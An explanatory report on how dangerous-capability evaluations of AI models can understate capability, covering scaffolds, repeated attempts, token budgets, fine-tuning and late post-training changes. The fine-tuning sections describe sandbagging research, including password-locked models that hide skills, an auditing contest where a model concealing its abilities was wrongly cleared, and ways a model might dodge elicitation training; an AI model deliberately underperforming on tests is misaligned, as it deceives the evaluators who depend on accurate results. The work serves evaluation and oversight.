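Starace ran the most direct test of whether stronger models gain less from scaffolding. He preregistered the prediction that they would, then tried five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web search, files and multi-step reasoning. The results contradicted his prediction. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, at 28 points. GPT-5.5's gap was only about 6 points,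 so the size of the gap seems to depend more on a model's family than on its strength.

The 28-point gap depends on how Starace treated a software fault that crashed some runs in the two more elaborate scaffolds. When he counted those crashes as wrong answers, the gap for Opus 4.7 fell to 14 points. An evaluator who never looked into the crashes would therefore have measured only half the benefit of the better scaffold. The study also has weaknesses. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, which probably made a scaffold with a separate planning step more valuable than it would be in normal use. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two.

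In small studies, noise can also look like a scaffold effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved between 53% and 73% of 15 simulated customer-service tasks, depending on the scaffold. But an exact repeat of the 73% run scored 87%. With so few tasks, rerunning the same scaffold changed the score by two-thirds as much as switching scaffolds did.

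The widest disagreement is between *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed public leaderboard results for 18 models and concluded that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did. Gundlach and colleagues measured accuracy for a given price and compared a general-purpose scaffold mostly with ones built for particular benchmarks, whereas *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three competent coding scaffolds on coding tasks. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the same change of scaffold could help one model and hurt another, and they had too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds matter less than they used to.

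Evaluators of a current model probably gain little by replacing one well-functioning coding scaffold with another. This is limited reassurance for evaluators working before release, because most of these studies used released models on familiar kinds of task, with scaffolds that already worked. Those evaluators have a new model whose behavior nobody outside the developer knows, and their largest gains come from repairing a scaffold that doesn't suit it, as with o1-preview. Training on tools may make outside scaffolds fit even less well if it ties a model to its developer's own formats.

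*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a model might be able to break into a network only with one scaffold and steal the data only with another. It would then look incapable of the whole attack if tested with either scaffold alone. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result when the aim is to measure maximum capability. This multiplies the number of runs that have to fit in the testing window.

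### One faulty scaffold, several low scores

METR tested GPT-4o on 77 tasks, including hacking a web application, breaking a cipher, training a model to recognise monkey species from their calls, and debugging software libraries. It used essentially the same scaffold for all of them, with tools for running commands, running Python and submitting an answer. A fault in how the scaffold parsed the model's replies would therefore have lowered the scores for cyber, AI research and general autonomy together.

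METR's definition of a spurious failure leads to the same conclusion. A failure is spurious only if a fix that works for one set of tasks will also work for nearly all others. If it isn't fixed, it will usually lower scores on those other tasks too. Trade-offs are more specific to particular tasks, because their fixes suit some tasks and not others.

Tool faults reduce success most on long tasks. If 2% of tool calls triggered a fault that ended the run, an agent that needed ten calls would get through all of them 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). OpenAI's cyber tests of o1 allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use, and at that rate an agent that needed all 60 would get through only 30% of the time. Real agents recover from many errors, so the true loss is usually smaller, but it still grows with the length of the task.

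Written questions about biology involve no tool calls. OpenAI tested o1's knowledge of biological threats partly by grading its long written answers, and a scaffold that mangled every command would not have changed those grades. Question-and-answer tests can produce other spurious failures, such as refusals or a grading script that misreads the format of an answer, but these have different causes and need a separate fix. Biology tests that give the model tools can still fail because of tool-call errors, as SecureBio found when GPT-5.5 submitted badly indented Python.

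If a new model answers questions and plans well but does poorly on every task that requires tools, evaluators have reason to suspect the scaffold. o1-preview showed this pattern before METR adapted its scaffold. The pattern isn't proof, because a model can know a great deal and still be a poor agent. Evaluators can check by reading a few failures on the easiest agentic tasks, which is quick enough even for a short testing window.

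## Sampling: how few attempts and short runs hide capability

Once a scaffold works, evaluators must decide how many times the model may try each task and how many tokens it may use per attempt. A short testing window lowers both limits. It also discourages a more compute-intensive method, in which the model works out several answers in parallel and a selection step keeps the best. Extra attempts help a model that succeeds only occasionally, and a larger token budget helps one that runs out of tokens before reaching a solution. Parallel computation helps only as far as the selection step can recognise a good answer.

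### Repeated attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred.

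Evaluators don't know *p*. They run the task *n* times, count *c* successes, and estimate:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain no success. Substituting *c*/*n* for *p* in the first formula is simpler, but on average it gives too low an answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) happens to show how much the number of runs matters. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, had failed all 16 attempts at a simulated attack that required gaining higher access rights on a small network. When OpenAI later ran the exercise 30 times, the agent succeeded once. OpenAI's main measure for these exercises is pass@12, and under the standard estimator that single success raises the score from 0 to 40%. The agent need not have improved, since an agent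 with a true success rate of one in 30 would fail 16 attempts in a row 58% of the time.

Repeated failures put an upper limit on *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, but the limit is often loose. After *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if *p* is 2% | 95% upper bound on *p* if every attempt fails |
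|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 30 | 45% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |

Ten straight failures are compatible with a success rate of 26%, and at that rate an attacker who also makes ten attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, evaluators need about 28 straight failures for every attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker with ten attempts, that means 285 straight failures.

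### When attempts are not independent

These results assume that attempts are independent and all have the same *p*. Neither assumption holds across a whole benchmark. The American and British government institutes for AI safety (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, o1 succeeded in 35% of all attempts and solved 45% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, o1 would have solved about 99% of the tasks at least once. It therefore failed every attempt at 55% of the tasks and succeeded in about 78% of its attempts at the others. Evaluators who put a benchmark's average score into the pass@k formula will greatly overestimate what retries can add.

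Attempts at a single task can also fail for the same reason. Suppose one prompt wording in ten leads a model to an approach that works 80% of the time, and the other nine never work (the numbers are invented). Ten attempts, each with a new randomly chosen wording, succeed at least once 57% of the time. If all ten attempts use the same randomly chosen wording, that figure falls to about 10%, because there is only a one-in-ten chance of choosing the wording that works. Evaluators who see ten failures under a single wording have therefore learnt little about the others, and the 26% bound applies only to the set-up they used.

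Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns why an attempt failed and changes the next one may do better than the formula predicts from the first few tries.

The number of attempts a test should count depends on the threat. US AISI and UK AISI counted repeated attempts for tasks where a user can easily check whether the model has succeeded, because that user can try again after a failure. An attacker can do this when searching for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer. Willison (2026) reports that the writer Drew Breunig concluded from British test results that defenders may have to use more tokens finding flaws than attackers use exploiting them.

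An attacker on a live, monitored network has fewer chances because one failure may raise the alarm. A novice following a model's laboratory instructions can ask for a hundred versions, but may be unable to tell which is right without testing them in the lab. A high pass@100 could therefore overstate the danger from the novice. In the search for software flaws, a low pass@1 could badly understate the danger.

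### Success against token budget

A single long run also gives results for every smaller token budget. Evaluators record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, count the run as a failure at any budget below that, and plot the success rate against the token budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test stopped too early to show the model's full capability.

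In mid-2025 these curves flattened early. METR gave four of its six DeepSeek and Qwen models 2 million tokens per run and the other two 8 million, and expected only one of the six to gain substantially from more tokens. A 2-million-token limit was defensible for those models but is a poor guide for current ones.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, reports that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. This change appeared in models from around November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long record with a summary so that the model can keep working. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

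Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. With a constant gain per doubling, that model would score 17.5% at 10 million and pass 20% at about 14 million. If 20% were the danger threshold, evaluators who stopped at 10 million tokens would wrongly clear the model, however many attempts they made.

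AISI's samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to determine the exact shape of the curves, and the study covered only cyber tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier AISI data from two cyber benchmarks. Scores on FrontierMath, TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam kept improving well beyond the budgets that published evaluations typically use. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

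AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that more tokens help most when the model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. In the cyber tests, the model also got feedback from the software on whether it had succeeded. That is realistic for an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked, but less so for someone who gets no such signal.

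METR has since found smaller effects. It allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR concluded that the models it compared were unlikely to benefit from more tokens.

| Test | Largest budget per attempt | Where the curve levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 32 million | only modest gains after 5 million |
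| AISI, capture-the-flag tasks | 50 million | still gaining between 10 and 50 million |
| AISI, *The Last Ones* | 100 million | still rising at the limit for Claude Mythos Preview |
| McFadyen and colleagues, HealthBench | 10 million | within the usual budget, about 16,000 |

The METR and AISI results may conflict less than they seem to. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, the model it tested is older than the newest ones AISI tested, and differences in scaffolds and interfaces make raw token counts hard to compare. METR also found that some curves jump near the end because the scaffold reminds the model to submit its solution when tokens run low. A model given that reminder at 5 million tokens might have scored higher there than the curve shows.

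### Long tasks run out first

A fixed token cap lowers scores more on longer tasks. AISI reports that, in its cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A task that would take a person an hour took millions of tokens. *The Last Ones* (TLO), the simulated corporate attack mentioned earlier, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators with a 10-million-token cap could therefore have repeated that exercise many times and recorded only failures.

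Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and “larger tasks use more compute”* separates two reasons for rising token use. Models may cost more to run relative to a person doing the same task, or they may be completing bigger tasks. Either makes an old token cap too small. Bigger tasks would do so even if models never got better at using extra tokens, because evaluators keep adding longer tasks.

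The time a task takes a human doesn't predict a model's token use well enough to set a safe token cap. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take humans more than eight hours on every attempt, within a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, but solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the cap.

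AISI knows that a cap of 2.5 million is too low to show what these models can do. It keeps the cap when measuring trends because using the same limit makes old and new models comparable, and because success rates without it are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate. The cap is sensible for tracking progress, but anyone using the resulting score to argue that a model is incapable would be relying on a score that AISI deliberately kept low.

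AISI estimated in July 2026 that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the leading models' time horizon, at an 80% success rate, from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the effect, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the same token cap may hide much more capability now than it did last year.

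### What long runs cost

Evaluators can sometimes afford more attempts and longer runs. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with the 50-million-token limit, and none reached $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, much less than the salaries of the people reading the transcripts. Irregular's hardest challenges cost more, at nearly $100 per run.

More time is harder to get. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites AISI figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6's best run on a 100-million-token budget took around ten hours. Testers can do ten such runs in parallel if the usage cap allows it, but they can't split one run into ten one-hour pieces, because each step depends on the last. After each repair to the scaffold, they need another ten hours to find out whether it worked on the full task, so a four-day window leaves time for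 few repairs.

Evaluators often make fewer long attempts than short ones. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, three comparison models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. If all five longer runs failed, the upper bound on the success rate would still be 45%.

Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is very high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail. An economical attacker would choose the budget where cost per success is lowest. A state-backed group might be willing to pay five times as much per success to reach a harder target, so an inability argument that covers such a group requires scores from larger budgets.

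### Parallel computation and the "pro" variants

Developers also sell parallel computation as a product. GPT-5's "pro" version, for instance, is the standard reasoning model in a setting that uses more computation in parallel. Suppose such a system generates *k* answers and submits one of them. If the selection step is perfect, its success rate equals the standard model's pass@k, and if it picks at random, the rate is just *p*. (A system that combines several partial answers into a new one could exceed pass@k.)

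OpenAI decided in 2025 that safety results for standard GPT-5 were "strong proxies" for the pro version and did not repeat those tests. It did run its biology capability tests on pro as well, explaining that parallel computation can raise some scores and that the model was already near the High threshold. It treated both versions as High in biology.

In March 2026, OpenAI released Thinking and Pro versions of GPT-5.4 on the same day. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covered the Thinking version. In *the current sota model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of risky work and had no public safety tests of its own. They had noticed the gap by accident, when they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the Thinking version and saw a marked improvement.

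A commenter replied that Pro probably used the same weights with scaffolding on top. OpenAI had said the same of o3-pro in 2025 and referred readers to the safety tests of o3. On this view, good tests of the standard model already cover Pro, because they should establish that the model is safe even inside an attacker's own scaffold. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post but still recommended that someone test such systems independently. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made a similar complaint about o3-pro. He argued that a system card is supposed to cover the system, and that a developer that skips a full assessment should say so.

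The commenter is right about the weights, but the argument holds only if the standard model's tests included comparable computation. Some evidence suggests that repeated attempts can substitute for pro. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade* reports 38% for the standard model with ten attempts, the same as Pro's score. OpenAI's cyber tests of GPT-5 used pass@12, which counts a task as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds. A biology test that grades the average answer doesn't capture this benefit, and McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts help most on question-and-answer benchmarks. It therefore made sense for OpenAI to make its exception for biology.

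*The Capability Frontier* warns that single runs underestimate capability, but taking the highest of several noisy scores overestimates it. METR constructed a hypothetical agent by taking the best real agent's result on each task. Its time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considered the 10-hour figure heavily inflated because it came from picking the luckiest agent on each task after seeing the results; a real pro system has to choose without knowing which answers are correct.

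For GPT-5.4, the missing tests probably mattered less than the post's title suggests. OpenAI had already put safeguards for High cyber capability in place, and Mahajan and the co-author themselves thought catastrophic misuse highly unlikely. The omission would matter more if a model scored just below a threshold and its developer released it without special safeguards, alongside an untested pro version.

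## Fine-tuning: the effort most easily left out

Unlike a better scaffold or a larger token budget, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Evaluators use it to remove refusals and to teach the model a test's format. It can also bring out a skill that none of their prompts revealed.

The outside testers of GPT-4 could not fine-tune it. According to Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, they looked for mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove, corrected them by hand, and checked whether the model could then complete the task. One of them hoped that future testers would "just do the fine-tuning". In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators could often still only send prompts and read the replies.

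### What fine-tuning requires

To fine-tune a model, evaluators need either its weights or an interface for training it. Charnock and colleagues class access to a helpful-only model as the shallowest kind of pre-release access, and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data as a deeper kind. Developers have some reason to hesitate, because the evaluators' training data and any ways they find around the safeguards could help an attacker if they leaked. The developer's staff also have to set up and supervise the access.

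Fine-tuning also needs examples of the task done well, which a specialist usually has to write or check. Like the practice tasks for a scaffold, these examples can't be reused as test questions, so a team with a small private test has to give up some of its questions or write new examples. After training, the evaluators have to run the tests again.

This work grows with the number of domains. A developer can make one helpful-only model and use it to test biology, cyber and AI research, but fine-tuning for each task needs its own data and specialists. In the earlier invented example, a 10-day window left 1.2 days per domain. A team could hardly collect good examples in that time, and would have no time left to train on them.

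### Experiments with deliberately hidden skills

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much capability a test has missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding a known amount of capability. They trained small models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could then fine-tune a model without the password and measure how much of the hidden performance returned.

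On tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths, training on a single good example often recovered most of the locked model's hidden capability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor examples gave worse results, even in large numbers. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its full capability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3's biology and cyber capabilities, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

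Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, so it needs a way to grade answers but no examples. It recovered most of the locked model's hidden skill in coding. It did much worse in maths, because the model started out so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built models with a stronger lock. When the password is missing, this lock changes the model's internal representations as well as its answers. Prompting still recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning did. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses both kinds of lock to develop a method that intervenes directly on parts of the network. The method starts from prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the opening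 words of the model's answer. Prefilling needs no examples or training, but it recovers only part of the hidden skill.

The experiment closest to a real testing window is a contest that AISI ran with FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities, and another team of three or four people tried to find them. For the first 160 person-hours, the second team was not allowed to train the models and relied mostly on transcripts and a wide range of prompts. It classified one of the five models correctly, and the only model it declared fit for deployment was Cedar, which was hiding its abilities on nearly everything.

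The team then got 80 more person-hours, this time with permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on one correct example from a task raised its scores so much that the team changed its mind. But with 21 combinations of model and task to judge, the team had less than four person-hours for each, and it never got round to training on the tasks that involve tools. One of these was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, the only test on which the other hiding model, Oak, underperformed. After the contest, the researchers trained Oak on one example from these exercises, and its score rose by 35 percentage points.

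This is direct evidence that a time limit can hide a capability that fine-tuning would have found, in this case on the agentic cyber test. But the 35 points overstate Oak's hidden capability, since the password raised its score by only 13. Some of the other 22 points probably came from new skill learnt from the example, and some may have been luck, because the method keeps whichever stage of training scores highest on the test.

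Honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. That gain is a false alarm for a team looking for deception, but a team measuring capability may have found ability that prompting had failed to elicit. Most honest models also reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves, so that gain fits neither description.

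Training the hiding models to stop refusing recovered none of their hidden capability, so a helpful-only model is no substitute for training on the task. It is uncertain whether fine-tuning would work as well on a model that came to underperform without being trained to. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock, and both of their hiding models came from the same Llama model.

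### OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning in deciding whether to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cyber. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing, and trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system. They removed only the refusals from one version, and also trained others for a particular domain.

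| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Biology questions, faulty laboratory protocols and web browsing | 264 capture-the-flag tasks with a command line and web browsing |
| Effect | Large gains on several tests | A slight gain on the hardest tasks, within the margin of error |
| Remaining weakness | Below experts at finding errors in protocols | No successes on simulated networks without hints |

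On one set of written questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the lack of refusals and the browsing tool. A team with a helpful-only model and a working browser might have measured much of that improvement in a short testing window, without training the model on biology.

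In the cyber tests there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. The model mostly failed because it managed time poorly, made faulty tool calls and gave up too early. Some of these failures look spurious, and the researchers used only simple scaffolds, so they may have underestimated what the model could do. They did try other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts and choosing among several possible next steps, but none improved performance by more than four percentage points.

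On most tests the fine-tuned versions scored below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a determined attacker might still do better. For example, the training data they used was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

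METR (2025) reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so even a developer with its own training system limited this work to fit a schedule. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine, including one to train the model on data closer to the protocol test. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its seven recommendations on elicitation, but only two of its six for further tests. METR was still concerned that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for what would count as High.

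### When fine-tuning can bound risk

Whether a fine-tuned test can support an inability argument depends on the threat. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, if the threat is a human attacker, the test works when the evaluators standing in for that attacker are at least as capable. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more capable than the lone terrorists they represent, at least until better training methods appear.

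If the threat is a model that performs worse in tests than in use, the evaluators' skill isn't enough. Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning would then give a reliable bound only if three things were true:

- A model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks.
- The training penalises underperformance.
- Underperformance disappears when the training penalises it.

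The first assumption can fail because there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five chosen at random and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, the training has a 50% chance of missing it. In a similar case from Taylor and colleagues, training on one task improved Cedar's results on others because Cedar underperformed on almost all of them, but training on other tasks wouldn't have exposed Oak's underperformance. A model might also detect that it didn't write the training examples, imitate them faithfully, and underperform again when it generates its own answers.

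Training a model on human examples may fail to penalise underperformance if the model's best approach differs from a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Redwood Research notes that AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training an agent to imitate those experts could make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but it can't reward a good strategy that the model never tries. A model could avoid such strategies on purpose, though people can often counter that by telling it what to try.

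The last assumption may not hold if there are too few examples. In the password experiments, one example was often enough, which is encouraging, but those experiments could test only for skills the researchers already knew the models had.

Redwood Research does not think fine-tuning for each task is always necessary. Training a model to be helpful should remove a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance will also appear during training. But this training would probably miss sandbagging aimed at a few important tests. Redwood thought the models available at the time were incapable of such targeted sandbagging, and concluded that prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. A developer has to make that judgement again for each more capable model.

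### Which domains get these tests

In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies rarely tested models both with and without their safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" Claude on the same hazards but didn't say how often it still refused. Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta described some cyber tests as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing.

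Practice has since improved in places, as METR's and SecureBio's access to a railfree GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The documented examples still differ by domain:

| Domain | Version with few or no refusals | Version trained for the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | o1, Claude 3 and 3.5, gpt-oss, GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude 3, gpt-oss |
| Cyber | gpt-oss | Claude 3, gpt-oss |
| Autonomous AI research | GPT-5.6 Sol, supplied to METR for its tests of long tasks | None among these models |

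Some of the gaps are reasonable. Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary version of OpenAI's o3 for cyber tests because it refused only 0.7% of the time, and they used a helpful-only version for biology. They left out AI research because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold in that domain and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change this. That was plausible for gpt-oss, but it would be a poor reason to skip the training for a model near the threshold.

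Training a model for a specific domain is much rarer than removing its refusals. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, says that only OpenAI had committed to domain-specific training, and that there was limited evidence it was following through. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI ran tests with such training only on older models.

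### If customers cannot fine-tune the model

Few people would dispute the need for these tests when a developer publishes the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary before such a release, because the developer has to consider every version of the model that other people could make. The developer of a closed model can object that its customers only send prompts, so a score that takes millions of dollars of training to reach would exaggerate what those customers could do.

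The objection is weaker if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Stanford HAI reports that training on ten harmful examples made two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, answer most harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the training data. Fine-tuning services usually have filters, but researchers have repeatedly got past them. A developer that offers fine-tuning should at least test what its customers could produce with it.

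Bowen and colleagues also point out that someone might steal the weights. A thief could then retrain the model with no filters, although a large training run would still take money and expertise. This matters most for an inability argument that covers well-funded groups or states. A developer could leave theft out by showing that its security would stop them, but the argument would then rely on security as well as on the model's inability.

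A small amount of fine-tuning can reveal what a model could do with the right prompt, even if outsiders can't steal the model or fine-tune it through a service. Anyone who happened on the right prompt could have obtained the 13 points that Oak gained from its password. Training on a few good examples is therefore useful for testing any closed model, whereas a training run costing millions is relevant mainly when the weights are open or might be stolen, or when a service lets users fine-tune the model.

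The developer can also train the model further. If a little extra training takes a model over a danger threshold during testing, the developer's next round of post-training might do the same by accident, even if no customer ever changes the weights.

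## What changes between the tested checkpoint and the released model

Post-training often continues after evaluators receive their checkpoint. While evaluators fix scaffolds and run tasks, the developer may be training the model to reason better, follow instructions more closely or refuse dangerous requests more often. Shortly before launch, the developer may also write a new system prompt (instructions the model receives before every conversation) and connect the model to tools such as web search.

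Evaluators can do everything right and still miss whatever these changes add. Write *k* for the true capability of the checkpoint they tested. With *c* for the released model's capability and *m* for the measured score, as before:

*c* − *m* = (*c* − *k*) + (*k* − *m*)

The checkpoint shortfall is *c* − *k*, and the elicitation shortfall is *k* − *m*. In the earlier example, a model scored 40 against a threshold of 60. If perfect elicitation would have added 12 points and later training adds another 9, the released model's capability is 61, just above the threshold. Either shortfall alone would have left it below 60. The checkpoint shortfall can also be negative, because some late changes make a model weaker.

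### Which late changes raise capability and which lower it

Further reinforcement learning raises capability most on tasks similar to the training tasks. If those tasks require general reasoning, scores can rise in every domain. Training on programming problems should raise scores more on cyber and AI research tasks, which are largely programming, than on a biology exam.

Better instruction following helps in any domain where the test involves tools. An agent that keeps to the required format loses fewer runs to spurious failures that evaluators would otherwise have to fix. Everyone who uses the released model, including attackers, benefits without having to make those fixes. Scores on essay questions about pathogens should change less, because the answers require little formatting.

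A new tool helps where it supplies something the model lacked. Browsing improved gpt-oss's scores in biology, for example, but rarely helped in cyber. When OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in January 2025, it planned to add web search for users later. This change had already received some testing, because OpenAI's outside red teaming, in which experts probe a model freely for harmful behaviour, included browsing (OpenAI, 2025). In the sessions comparing o3-mini with two other models, at least one model browsed the web in 19.5% of attempts.

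Safety training lowers scores, mostly in biology and cyber, where requests are most likely to look harmful. It may also lower them by accident. OpenAI tested o1 with and without safety training on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. Given ten attempts, o1 won at least a bronze medal in 27% of the competitions without safety training and 24% with it, a difference of only about two competitions. The evidence from o1-preview is clearer, because it often refused to write a copy of OpenAI's own API, a subtask in a test of autonomy. An inability argument can't rely on these lower scores, because an attacker may get past the refusals.

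Developers also make changes to save money. They can shorten the model's thinking or compress its weights, and either may make the model somewhat less capable on hard problems.

| Change after testing starts | Usual effect | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Raises capability | All domains if it improves general reasoning; mainly cyber and AI research if the tasks are programming |
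| Better instruction and format following | Raises capability | Tests with tools or strict answer formats, in every domain |
| More training on tool use | Raises capability | Agentic tasks in every domain |
| New tools in the product | Raises capability | Domains where the tool supplies something the model lacked |
| Safety training | Lowers what the model does on request | Biology and cyber |
| Shorter thinking or compressed weights | Lowers capability | Hard problems in every domain |
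| New system prompt | Either | Depends on what it tells the model to do |

The table is based mostly on how each change works, because a developer usually makes several changes at once and the effect of each is hard to measure separately.

### OpenAI's o1 in December 2024

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024. On several tests in its system card, the new model did no better than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September:

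| Test | o1-preview | o1, as tested |
|---|---|---|
| University-level hacking tasks, 12 attempts | 25% | 13% |
| Professional-level hacking tasks, 12 attempts | 16% | 13% |
| MLE-bench, bronze medal or better, ten attempts | 37% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems), average of single attempts | 41.3% | 40.9% |

The industry analyst Dylan Patel complained publicly that o1 was worse than the preview in many ways. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that OpenAI had run these tests on an earlier checkpoint "that does not follow instructions as well". According to Roon, the released o1 was better than the preview in every meaningful way.

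The first edition of the card had warned readers that scores for the model in production "may vary slightly", as OpenAI put it. On 19 December, two weeks after the release, OpenAI added a section that named two checkpoints and assigned the tests to them. Together with OpenAI's other statements, it gives this record:

| Version of o1 | Who tested it, and for what |
|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint | METR, for autonomy |
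| Near-final checkpoint | OpenAI, for dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework; outside red-teamers |
| Release of 5 December | OpenAI, for refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals), safety of the chain of thought, and performance in other languages |
| Update of 17 December | OpenAI, for benchmark scores it published for software developers |

OpenAI therefore tested whether the released version would refuse harmful requests and how much harm an older version could do. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI is less exact than in the table about which versions were tested. It says the red-teamers used various snapshots between October and early December, and that the American and British AI safety institutes tested "a version of the o1 model".

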